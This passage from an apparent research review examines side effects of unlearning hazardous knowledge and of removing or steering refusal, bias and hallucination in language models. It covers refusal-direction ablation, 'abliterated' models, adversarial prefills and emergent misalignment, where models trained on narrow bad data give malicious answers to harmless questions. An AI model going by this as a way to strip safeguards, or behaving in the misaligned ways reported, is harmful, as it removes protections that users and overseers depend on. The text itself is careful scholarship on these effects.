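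The damage also depended on the amount of training. Across eight saved versions, accuracy fell steadily under RMU, whereas under ELM it fell sharply and then partly recovered. Stopping ELM early would therefore have left the model more damaged than continuing.

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends on the method, not the model, because it was nearly identical across model families. This conclusion is well supported for ELM, which they ran on four families. They ran RMU on two and the other six methods only on Llama, so GradDiff or TAR might do better with a different model or different settings.

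Rinberg and colleagues' most surprising result is that unlearning reduced accuracy far more on the WMDP questions themselves than on new questions about the same or neighbouring topics. They take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts in place. If so, unlearning has failed to remove the target knowledge while damaging knowledge of distant topics.

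However, some of the gap may be what a good removal should produce. Their procedure reduced a WMDP question about how anthrax toxin forms to the topic *Bacillus anthracis*, then generated new questions from facts in Wikipedia. Many of those facts are presumably harmless, so a model should still know them. Separating the two explanations would require questions that test the same hazardous knowledge in different words.

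Su and colleagues compared 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, ten from each of ten subject areas. They unlearned each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using three algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards its own predictions after lowering the scores of the target tokens. In all six combinations of model and algorithm, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages from the same area and least on passages from distant areas.

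Gradient ascent, which had no term to protect a retain set, did by far the most harm. In Qwen it multiplied perplexity on the forget set by 12.85 on average, even more than in Llama. Unlearning some subjects caused wider damage than unlearning others, and some subjects were more easily damaged whichever one was the target.

On multiple-choice questions, Llama's accuracy changed as follows after gradient ascent:

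| Questions about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| The same subject area | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Distant subject areas | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Areas far from the forget set's subject lost about 80% as much accuracy as other passages on that subject. This suggests two kinds of damage, one that depends on closeness to the target and a general one that affects everything. A retain set of unrelated text might prevent much of the general damage, so these figures are probably close to a worst case. Su and colleagues didn't repeat the accuracy check with the gentler algorithms.

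### Knowledge holes

Both of these studies used questions chosen in advance. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for questions that an unlearned model would fail. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question whose answer isn't in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

They first took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. If the forget set explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For a wider search, they trained a second model, Llama 2 7B, to find failures by reinforcement learning:

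1. The searching model receives a starting question and writes a new one.
2. The unlearned model answers it.
3. A third model, GPT-4o mini, judges the exchange. It gives 10 points if the question is valid and the answer is gibberish, fewer points for better answers, and none if the question is invalid.
4. The searching model trains on this score, with bonuses for variety so that it doesn't repeat one successful question.
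5. The researchers keep every question that scored 10, then discard near-duplicates, invalid questions and any that the forget set could answer.

They applied this to four unlearned models. Three were versions of Mistral 7B that had unlearned 50 harmful exchanges about topics such as drugs and weapons. The fourth was Zephyr 7B, from which RMU had removed knowledge of hazardous biology. MT-Bench in the table is a set of open-ended questions, and a language model grades the answers out of 10. An answer counts as useless if it scored 1, which usually meant it was incomplete or gibberish.

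| Method | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after | Useless answers, keyword questions | Useless answers, searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers (LLMU) | 53.5%, 51.2% | 6.70, 5.08 | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 53.5%, 51.6% | 6.70, 5.49 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPO with retain training | 53.5%, 53.6% | 6.70, 6.04 | 31.7% | 82.3% |
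| RMU | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.26, 6.96 | 45.7% | 98.7% |

The original models gave useless answers to none of the keyword questions and at most 1% of the searched ones. Some of the unlearned models' failures were on ordinary subjects. The model trained by gradient ascent with a KL penalty repeated the word "here" over and over when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The NPO model couldn't answer a question about how to catch a butterfly.

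The figure of 98.7% refers to 74 of 75 questions, which Ko and colleagues kept because the model had already failed them as badly as possible, so it isn't a failure rate in ordinary use. If a model failed 1% of a million harmless questions, a search that collected 75 of those 10,000 failures would still produce a failure rate of 100%. The search does show that such questions exist, that they are varied, and that MMLU scores reveal little about them.

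Scores from a single training run with LLMU make the problem with the searched questions clearer. Before any unlearning, the keyword questions averaged 7.26.

| Training step | Harmful responses remaining | Average score, keyword questions | Average score, searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.16 | 1.71 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.01 | 1.27 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.45 | 1.13 |

At step 400, the model answered the keyword questions almost as well as before, yet the search still found questions that it answered terribly, so the searched score is nearly useless for judging how severe the damage is. The keyword score is more informative. Nearly all the damage it measured came between steps 600 and 740, as the last 4% of harmful responses disappeared. In this run, a developer could have avoided most of the damage by accepting a few remaining harmful responses.

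The keyword questions come closer to measuring a failure rate because nobody selected them for failure, but they still overstate the risk to a typical user, who seldom asks about subjects so close to the forget set. The damage also depends on training details. The main experiments with LLMU changed the model through a small set of added weights. When Ko and colleagues instead trained all the weights, at a fiftieth of the learning rate, useless answers fell to between 21% and 24% of keyword questions and about 60% of searched ones, depending on which model judged them. The MT-Bench score barely changed, averaging 6.62. The amount of damage varied a lot from one run to the next.

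The claim that standard benchmarks miss the damage is also only partly right. MMLU did miss it, but scores on MT-Bench, where a model writes its own answers, fell clearly in the three Mistral models. On the searched questions, the RMU model's average fluency score fell from 4.63 to 1.05 out of 5. Some "knowledge holes" may therefore be failures of writing rather than knowledge.

RMU's failures were also closer to its target than those of the other methods. The questions the search found for RMU were mostly about viruses, vaccines and related research, while those for the Mistral models covered cooking, entertainment and folklore. This fits RMU's sensitivity to keywords. Its forget set came from biomedical papers, which contain much harmless biology, so part of the loss is due to how broadly the developers defined the target.

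Ko and colleagues then tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the questions they had found. Useless answers to keyword questions fell from 38.5% to zero, but harmful responses came back. Of the model's responses to the forget set, 10% were harmful after it was trained on good answers, and 90% after it was trained to match the original model's probabilities. The repair questions were harmless, so they are unlikely to have retaught the model this material. The model had probably kept the harmful knowledge, and repairing the collateral damage also undid the suppression.

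Ko and colleagues also started again from the original model and added 700 of the questions their search had found to the retain set before unlearning. No harmful responses came back, but the model still failed 62% of the questions it had been trained to retain, down from about 90%. A new search then found more questions, and 87% of the model's answers to them were useless. In two more rounds, the figures were 95% and 92%.

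That comparison is more pessimistic than the evidence supports. This kind of search finds failures even in a lightly damaged model, so finding new ones doesn't show that the repair made no progress. The keyword questions are again a better guide. The share of useless answers to them fell to 8% after the first round, rose to 65% after the second and fell to 28% after the third. The retain set also stayed at 817 examples throughout, so the 700 added questions replaced most of the originals. Enlarging the set would have been a fairer test of whether repair can work.

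### Retain cost and counterfactual tuning

A developer can also train a model to give a different answer instead of making the right one less likely. Refusal methods train it to say that it doesn't know. Counterfactual tuning trains it on false answers, such as a wrong birthplace for Stephen King. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared these approaches on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting 200 real public figures. Their measure, the retain cost, is

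C_r = Δ_r / Δ_f

where Δ_f and Δ_r are the drops in accuracy on the forget set and the retain set. It resembles the collateral ratio ρ, but uses accuracy instead of perplexity. The drops in the table are in percentage points, and the last three methods are forms of counterfactual tuning.

| Method | Δ_f, Llama 3 8B | Δ_r, Llama 3 8B | C_r, Llama 3 8B | C_r, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 45.5 | 12.8 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
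| NPO | 57.2 | 18.9 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 40.6 | 17.9 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| AltPO | 64.3 | 39.4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DPO with false answers | 55.5 | 51.1 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Training on false passages | 29.9 | 38.9 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

Training on false passages harmed the retain set more than the forget set in both models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to contradictions in the training text. For example, King might be born in Beijing in one passage and in London in another. The gradients pulled the weights in opposing directions for nearly half of the pairs of false passages, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages.

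They then wrote false biographies that agreed with one another, which removed almost all of the opposing gradients. In Llama, accuracy on the forget set fell from 48.8% with the contradictory passages to 37.6% with the consistent ones, while accuracy on the retain set barely changed (57.2% to 56.6%). Relative to the original model's scores, the retain accuracy lost for each point of forget accuracy lost fell from about 0.80 points to 0.65. Contradictions therefore explain some of the damage, but by this measure consistent falsehoods still do more than twice as much damage as gradient ascent.

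Gradient ascent's low ratio of damage to forgetting is compatible with its collapse on TOFU. Damage builds up during training, which a single ratio doesn't show, so gradient ascent can look efficient if training stops before the collapse. The methods also stopped at different points. NPO forgot more than gradient ascent in Llama, and the last part of the forgetting can do the most damage, as the run with LLMU showed. Small differences in the ratio are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. The gap between counterfactual tuning and the other methods is harder to explain this way, because counterfactual tuning, which trains on false passages, forgot the least in Llama and still did far more damage than gradient ascent.

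Counterfactual tuning meant to remove facts about particular people also made the models more prone to invent things about other subjects. Ye and colleagues tested this with HaluEval, a benchmark for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). Llama's share of results without hallucination fell from 70.8% to between 38% and 45% after the three counterfactual methods, compared with about 66% after gradient ascent or NPO. In Mistral, DPO with false answers lowered the share from 81.9% to 33.5%.

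Refusal training seemed to have the opposite effect in Llama, raising its HaluEval score to 85.1%. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model was just refusing more often, which HaluEval rewards. In Mistral, the same training lowered the score from 81.9% to 76.4%.

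## What else changes when refusal is removed

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could cause harm. Some users remove this behavior because it also blocks legitimate work, and they tend to assume the edited model is otherwise unchanged.

### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each one largely depended on a single direction in its activations. When they erased this direction, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and they reported minimal effect on other capabilities. When they added it, the model refused even harmless requests. Erasing a direction could stop refusals just by breaking something that refusal needs, but since adding it produced refusals, the direction probably carries something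 close to refusal itself.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because a request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, although those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused, both when it should and when it shouldn't. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the kinds, and suggests that other features, specific to each kind, shape the style of the refusal.

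The "one direction" account approximates well how a deletion affects refusals, but it doesn't accurately describe how models represent them. If a model's safety refusals and its responses to unclear or unanswerable questions rely on a shared component, deleting that component could also change how the model handles uncertainty.

### Short answers and long reasoning

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* provides the best-controlled evidence on capabilities, from an MMLU test of six models. The table gives each model's original percentage of correct answers and the change in percentage points after each deletion.

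| Model | Original score | Change without refusal direction | Change without random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Every score stayed within 2.1 points of the original, and four of the six models did slightly better without their refusal direction. Removing the refusal direction changed scores by an average of −0.1 points, compared with +0.1 for removing a random direction. A test of this size could miss a loss of about a point in a single model, but would have detected a large one. But the models only had to answer with a letter, so the test provides little evidence about longer work.

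Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did worse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) deleted a refusal direction from four of them and gave them three hard tests: the 2025 AIME (an American mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning puzzles). The edited models scored lower in 10 of the 12 comparisons. They typically lost 5–30% of their original score, so a model that had solved 60% of the problems would drop to between 57% and 42%.

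Single comparisons here are noisy. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. But if the edit made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, 10 or more falls out of 12 would occur only about 2% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because results from the same model aren't independent, but the edit still most likely caused some real loss.

Differences between the models can't fully explain the gap between the two studies, since both included Qwen3 8B. Its MMLU score rose by 0.7 points, but it must have done worse on at least one of the three reasoning tests, because all but two of the 12 results fell.

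Answer length is a more promising explanation. Suppose an edit adds a 0.1% chance, at each step, of a mistake the model never recovers from. A one-step answer then fails 0.1% of the time, while a 300-step answer fails 26% of the time. An edit could therefore barely affect accuracy on MMLU but greatly reduce it on competition problems, without damaging any particular skill.

Unfinished answers may also contribute to the loss. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how often reasoning chains hit the length limit on harmful requests. With the version of the edit used in the capability tests, the share rose in all four models, to between 2.4% and 4.1%. The rate on hard mathematics may be different, but if it is similar, it is too low to account for most of the loss. Another version of the edit left 40% of the chains unfinished in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and some of these ended in loops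 or gibberish.

The direction itself may also have been less specific to refusal. A chain of thought that ends in a refusal differs in many ways from one that ends in an answer, and a direction fitted to the contrast may pick up some of those differences. Yamaguchi and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. But they reported no random-direction control for the capability tests, so the loss might come from any disruption to long reasoning. Testing the same model with and without its chain of thought, and with random edits of the same size, would distinguish these explanations.

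For now, the MMLU results are good evidence that removing refusal doesn't affect a model's stored knowledge, but weak evidence about models that reason at length, as the strongest current ones do. Tests on practical tasks are also inconclusive. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared original and edited versions of two models on cybersecurity work and found no consistent advantage for either version.

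The MMLU study also found a change in models' reports about their own intentions. It asked models whether they had intended a given response, including some responses whose opening words an attacker had supplied. Llama 3.1 8B originally labeled 56.2% of its ordinary responses and 28.6% of the tampered ones as intended. Without its refusal direction, it labeled 60.6% of each kind as intended, so its reports no longer distinguished the two.

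Part of this effect isn't specific to refusal, since deleting random directions shrank Llama's gap from 27.6 points to 10.9 on average and closed Qwen3 14B's completely. Part of it may also be entailed loss, because models often disowned the tampered responses by appealing to safety rules, and a model that no longer treats a request as off limits has less reason to disown the answer.

### 21,600 bets on shares

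Fafuła's study of stock-market bets is the most direct test of whether removing refusal changes an unrelated disposition. It compared the original versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with versions from which a third party had removed refusal. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' reports and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. The four versions made 21,600 bets in total, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five repetitions.

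The original models never refused in their 10,800 bets, so removing refusal did not have to change how they bet.

Fafuła preregistered three predictions before collecting the main data. Only the first passed as planned. The table gives the change from the original to the edited model.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered, confirmed |
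| Bets with stated confidence of 0.45 or less | 0.00 points | −0.15 points | Preregistered, not confirmed |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 | Preregistered, but reported as exploratory |
| Concessions ("although", "despite") per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 | Exploratory |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
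| Bets with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points | Exploratory |

The rise in optimism is the strongest result. The 95% interval is 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. A rising market can't explain it, because each edited model and its original read the same evidence about the same weeks. The edited models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Fafuła ran the test on 20 large companies, then on 40 medium-sized ones, and found the shift in both groups.

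The second prediction was that the edited models would make fewer low-confidence bets. Almost no bets in any version fell below the threshold, so there was too little data to test this properly. With a looser threshold of 0.60, which Fafuła chose after seeing the data, Gemma's share of low-confidence bets rose from 16% to 30% after editing, the opposite of what he had predicted.

The third prediction was about expressions of doubt. Each model had to write one sentence arguing against its own bet, and both edited models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" in it. Fafuła had planned to finalize the word list before the run but did so afterwards, so he treats the result as exploratory. The result also depends on whether concessions count as doubt. If they do, the total rises slightly in Gemma (from 4.47 to 4.90 per 100 words) and falls in Qwen (from 4.74 to 3.57), so the safer claim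 is that explicit words of uncertainty became rarer.

Stated confidence rose in one edited model and fell in the other, which Fafuła considers the most surprising result. He argues that if the edited models were just speaking more freely, both should have become more confident. This argument depends heavily on Gemma, whose average confidence fell by less than a hundredth. His stronger argument is that the original models never refused this task, so the edit had no suppressed opinion to release.

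A model's stated confidence also had little to do with how consistently it bet. Fafuła had each version make every decision five times, and all five bets agreed in 91–95% of cases, even for the edited Gemma, which stated lower confidence.

Worse instruction-following doesn't explain the shifts. All four versions returned their answers in the required format every time, and Qwen's scores on the other checks did not change after the edit. When Gemma was asked what event would reverse its bet, however, the share of its answers that named a concrete price or level fell from 95% to 85%.

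The extra optimism counts as collateral damage, but it is unclear whether it did any harm, because the task is too close to a coin flip to show which inclination is better. No version beat buying the shares and holding them. The edited Gemma made an average of 0.57% a week on the large companies when the market rose and lost 0.61% when it fell, while the original stayed close to zero in both cases. The index of large companies gained 15.4% over the period, so someone who looked only at profits could easily have mistaken the optimism for skill.

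Software errors nearly produced different conclusions. In a pilot, Fafuła compared an edited model with its original, but different programs had compressed the two. The edited model seemed to have lost its low-confidence answers, which he called an "excision of doubt". The uncompressed Gemma models later showed the reverse. Repeated bets on the same decision also disagreed far more often in the pilot than in the main study (in 45% of cases with five repetitions). In the main study, he had to collect all of the edited Gemma's bets again because the outdated template had garbled its instructions. Other studies of edited models shared online could contain similar errors.

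The study was limited to one task, in Polish, with one role for the model, over a single 18-week period. Both edited models came from the same source, which hasn't fully published its method, and the study didn't include a version with a random edit of similar size. The shift might come from something else the source did, or from any change to the weights, rather than from removing refusal. Fafuła also notes that the models may have become more positive or agreeable in general. Testing them on medical prognoses or construction schedules would help show whether they are optimistic in general or only on this task.

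A link between refusing and admitting ignorance could explain part of the change in language. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared safety refusals with abstention, where a model declines because it lacks the information to answer. The two had different but overlapping directions in three models. When the researchers used a direction found only from harmless questions to suppress abstention, the models also refused far fewer harmful requests. A random direction had almost no such effect. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes related work that found a large component shared by safety refusal and abstention.

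These findings make it plausible that removing refusal would weaken expressions of doubt. But Lim and colleagues measured how suppressing abstention affects refusal. Explaining Fafuła's result would require the reverse effect, which overlap between the two directions doesn't guarantee. In one of the three models, removing the part of the abstention direction that overlapped with refusal made no detectable difference to the side effect on refusal.

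### Removing refusal in one area

Some developers want a model to stop refusing requests only in certain areas. A company that tests computer security, for example, may need help with attacks but still want the model to refuse requests for hate speech. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried this with machine unlearning. They targeted refusals in either cybersecurity or a category they called safety, and measured refusals in seven areas. The table shows the percentage of requests refused when they targeted safety.

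| Area | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 13.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 7.0 |
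| *MMLU accuracy* | 59.1 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 |

In Mistral, refusals fell by 57 points each on bias and cybersecurity, about as much as on the target, but barely changed on toxicity. In Qwen, refusals fell by 38 points on bias and 29 on toxicity, less than on the target.

Targeting cybersecurity was much more selective. Mistral's refusals in that area fell from 67% to 6%, while its refusals on safety fell from 94% to 64% and those on bias fell by only two percentage points. The difference may partly reflect how the categories were defined. "Safety" is a vague label that could cover many kinds of harmful request, and a language model sorted the prompts into categories. Mushtaq and colleagues also found that the safety concept overlapped more with the others in Mistral's activations, and measuring this overlap might help to forecast such damage.

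MMLU scores fell by about one point in Mistral and less in Qwen. The drops were small partly because the researchers saved several versions during training and chose ones whose accuracy on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. The study therefore shows that a model can lose refusals in several areas while keeping its MMLU score, but not that this usually happens with this kind of training.

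At least some of the lost refusals were collateral damage in the strict sense, because a modified method avoided them. When the researchers added refusals from the other areas to the retain set, Mistral refused 69.5% of cybersecurity requests, slightly more than the original model. It also recovered part of the loss on bias, refusing 56.5% of those requests, up from 39.5% with the unmodified method. Refusals on safety stayed low, at 40.9%.

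Fewer refusals can be an improvement. The original Mistral model refused 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the original Qwen model refused 51.5%. Those rates fell to 34.5% and 10.5%. The study mainly counted refusals, so it doesn't show how harmful the new answers were.

### Is this "emergent misalignment"?

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread of lost refusals emergent misalignment. The term comes from a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found that the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A model might praise violence when asked an ordinary question about its wishes. In both cases, a narrow change to a model spreads to areas that nobody targeted.

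A model that answers more harmful requests is different from one that gives harmful answers unasked. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice. It gave misaligned answers to harmless questions, but a standard test with harmful requests showed no strong effect. They conclude that emergent misalignment mainly concerns harmful answers to harmless questions. Mushtaq and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models refused fewer of the requests they were supposed to refuse, but didn't report whether the models turned malicious on ordinary questions.

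The term "emergent misalignment" usually implies a broader change than a loss of refusals. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked models to rate their own harmfulness. The average rating was 1.30 for the original models, 2.58 for models misaligned with code, and 3.84 for models misaligned with trivia. A drop in refusals alone is not evidence of such a change, so "loss of refusal outside the target" is a more accurate, if clumsier, name for what Mushtaq and colleagues measured.

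Rao and colleagues also question how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model, which stayed well behaved even after the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. Earlier work had reported a sudden internal change that coincided with the change in behaviour, but Rao and colleagues found none that did so reliably.

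They overstate their evidence in the title. They reproduced the initial misalignment, and their results mostly undermine claims about how quickly it can be reversed and what it looks like inside a model. They trained only one model, mainly on one kind of advice. The refusal rates that Mushtaq and colleagues measured would stand even if emergent misalignment turned out to be an artefact.

### How far the comparison with patients goes

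The closest human parallel to Fafuła's result is the wheel game. Patients with vmPFC damage understood the odds as well as healthy people did but bet too much when the odds were poor. The edited models followed instructions about as well as before but bet differently. In both cases, a test of capability alone would have missed the change.

The resemblance to EVR is weaker. He kept his high test scores but made decisions that ruined his finances, while nobody has shown that the edited models bet worse than the originals. He also struggled to choose a restaurant, and the preferences of patients with vmPFC damage shift more from moment to moment than healthy people's do, but the edited models were as consistent as the originals. None of these studies tested whether a model without refusal is slow to give up an option that no longer brings rewards, which is the deficit found most consistently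 in these patients.

Answering harmful requests doesn't show that a model's moral judgment has changed. Removing refusal is meant to make the model answer them, and it could still call an act wrong while explaining how to do it. Its answers therefore don't justify comparing it with patients who approve of pushing a man off a bridge. Testing for a change in moral judgment would mean giving the same dilemmas to the original model, the edited model, and a version with a random direction removed.

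The patients usually passed tests of intelligence, but even this part of the comparison may not apply to models, since the reasoning models did worse on hard problems after refusal was removed.

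## What else changes when other dispositions are suppressed

Fafuła found that removing refusal made two models bet more optimistically on shares. Developers' attempts to weaken other dispositions, including bias, sycophancy and hallucination, also have side effects. Nearly all the tests steer or ablate the model while it runs.

### Suppressing refusal, hallucination and bias

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *SteeringSafety*. They suppressed refusal, hallucination and bias separately in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and gave each altered model 18 tests. They split hallucination into contradicting or going beyond a text the user supplied (intrinsic) and inventing facts (extrinsic). They split bias into relying on stereotypes (implicit) and agreeing with toxic statements about a group (explicit).

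The researchers compared five methods. DIM deletes a difference-of-means direction throughout the model. ACE deletes one at a single layer and adds back its average value on examples without the target behaviour. CAA, PCA and LAT add or subtract a multiple of a direction, and differ in how they find it and where they apply it. For each method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that changed the target behaviour most, excluding any setting that shifted the model's next-token probabilities too far on ordinary instructions.

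If y is the original score on a test and y′ the score after the intervention, their two measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over tests of the target

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other tests)

The second formula measures side effects rather than the shared representations that may cause them, so "drift" is a clearer name for it. A model that loses 20 points on one of four tests and nothing on the others has a drift of √(400/4) = 10. If it instead loses 5 points on each test, the average loss is the same but the drift is only 5, because the formula gives extra weight to losses concentrated in a few tests.

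The table shows drift in percentage points, combining all three models and five methods.

| Area affected | What the tests cover | Refusal suppressed | Hallucination suppressed | Bias suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | Sycophancy, brand bias, posing as a person, befriending users to keep them talking | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgment | Short moral dilemmas | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
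| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, distorting a text when rephrasing it | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | Intrinsic and extrinsic | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | Implicit and explicit | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | Harmful requests | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | Science questions | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Social behaviour and normative judgment changed the most, and reasoning barely changed. Of the 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger, and made up 84% of the squared drift. The main exception was epistemic integrity after refusal was suppressed, where improvements made up 70% of the squared drift.

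The refusal column probably understates the effect of removing refusal, because three of the five methods barely removed it. On validation prompts, models answered 54–80% of harmful requests after DIM or ACE was applied, but only 1–7% after the other three methods. If those three had caused no drift in social behaviour, the drift for DIM and ACE would be about 20 points instead of 12.9. In the worst case, a social behaviour score fell by 76 points.

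Some of this loss may follow directly from removing refusal. When a lonely user asks a chatbot to be their best friend, the answer that scores well is often a mild refusal, such as a reminder that the chatbot is a program. A model that no longer refuses may also stop giving that reminder. The social tests are also rough, since each has about 110 prompts and is judged by another language model, GPT-4o. Siu and colleagues treat these results as trends, not precise measurements.

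The result for reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the models had to answer the multiple-choice questions with a single token. The reasoning models that lost accuracy without their refusal direction were writing long chains of thought, which these tests don't involve. On a separate test with questions about long documents, no score changed by more than 6.1 points. But Llama originally got only 26% of those questions right, and guessing among four options would get 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

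Siu and colleagues compared the altered models with the originals, so their comparison doesn't show whether any interference of similar strength would have the same effects. It probably wouldn't, since *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that random directions changed behaviour scores by about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the median significant side effect of a real steering direction was 0.20 to 0.25.

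### How the results vary by model

Suppressing refusal fairly consistently made models more sycophantic and more inclined to befriend users. It also increased explicit bias and worsened moral judgment, though these effects ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen. In the worst case, accuracy on moral dilemmas fell by 26 points.

No method reduced extrinsic hallucination much in Gemma or Qwen, though CAA and PCA improved Llama's score by about half. Intrinsic hallucination was easier to reduce, but reducing it made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. The largest shifts in the study were 28 points to the left and 25 to the right.

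These political shifts are hard to interpret because the models often gave neither of the permitted answers. Across the main experiments, this happened 67% of the time with Llama and 35% of the time with Gemma. Siu and colleagues therefore ignored the replies and scored whichever permitted answer had the higher probability. The shifts are real changes inside the model, but a user might never see them as opinions in its replies.

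Suppressing bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, probably because the models already scored well, but it still changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. Bias may also not be a single, unified disposition. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues fitted eight bias directions to one benchmark, where scores improved by 12.8% on average. On two other bias benchmarks, the gains were 8.3% and 1%.

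Dividing effectiveness by drift gives a rough idea of how much each intervention achieves relative to its side effects. The table shows the best method for each model and target.

| Target | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5.96 (ACE) | 7.91 (ACE) | 9.68 (ACE) |
| Hallucination | 0.04 (CAA) | 1.76 (PCA) | 1.20 (ACE) |
| Bias | 7.05 (LAT) | 5.61 (DIM) | 8.37 (LAT) |

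Refusal had the most severe side effects but also by far the largest intended effect, so its ratios of intended effect to side effects are high. The ratios for bias make the results look better than they are, because effectiveness is measured relative to the room for improvement, so a rise from 90% to 92% counts as 20%, while drift is measured in absolute points. Hallucination did worst on this measure, and in Gemma even the best method had almost no effect on it.

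Siu and colleagues also applied the intervention only to prompts that resembled the target. This usually reduced drift while keeping the intervention effective. But when they suppressed intrinsic hallucination in Llama this way, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests, far more biased and worse at moral dilemmas. Smaller versions of Qwen, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, also drifted most in social behaviour when refusal was the target. No model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold in the largest models.

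### Steering social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a similar test on a much larger commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used a second network to find directions, or features, each active on a recognisable kind of text. They then turned 29 features related to bias and politics up and down on a scale from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU and on a set of medical questions stayed fairly stable for every feature. Outside that range, it fell steeply.

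Side effects appeared well inside the safe range. Turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A developer who turned this feature down to reduce gender bias would therefore also reduce age bias, a welcome side effect.

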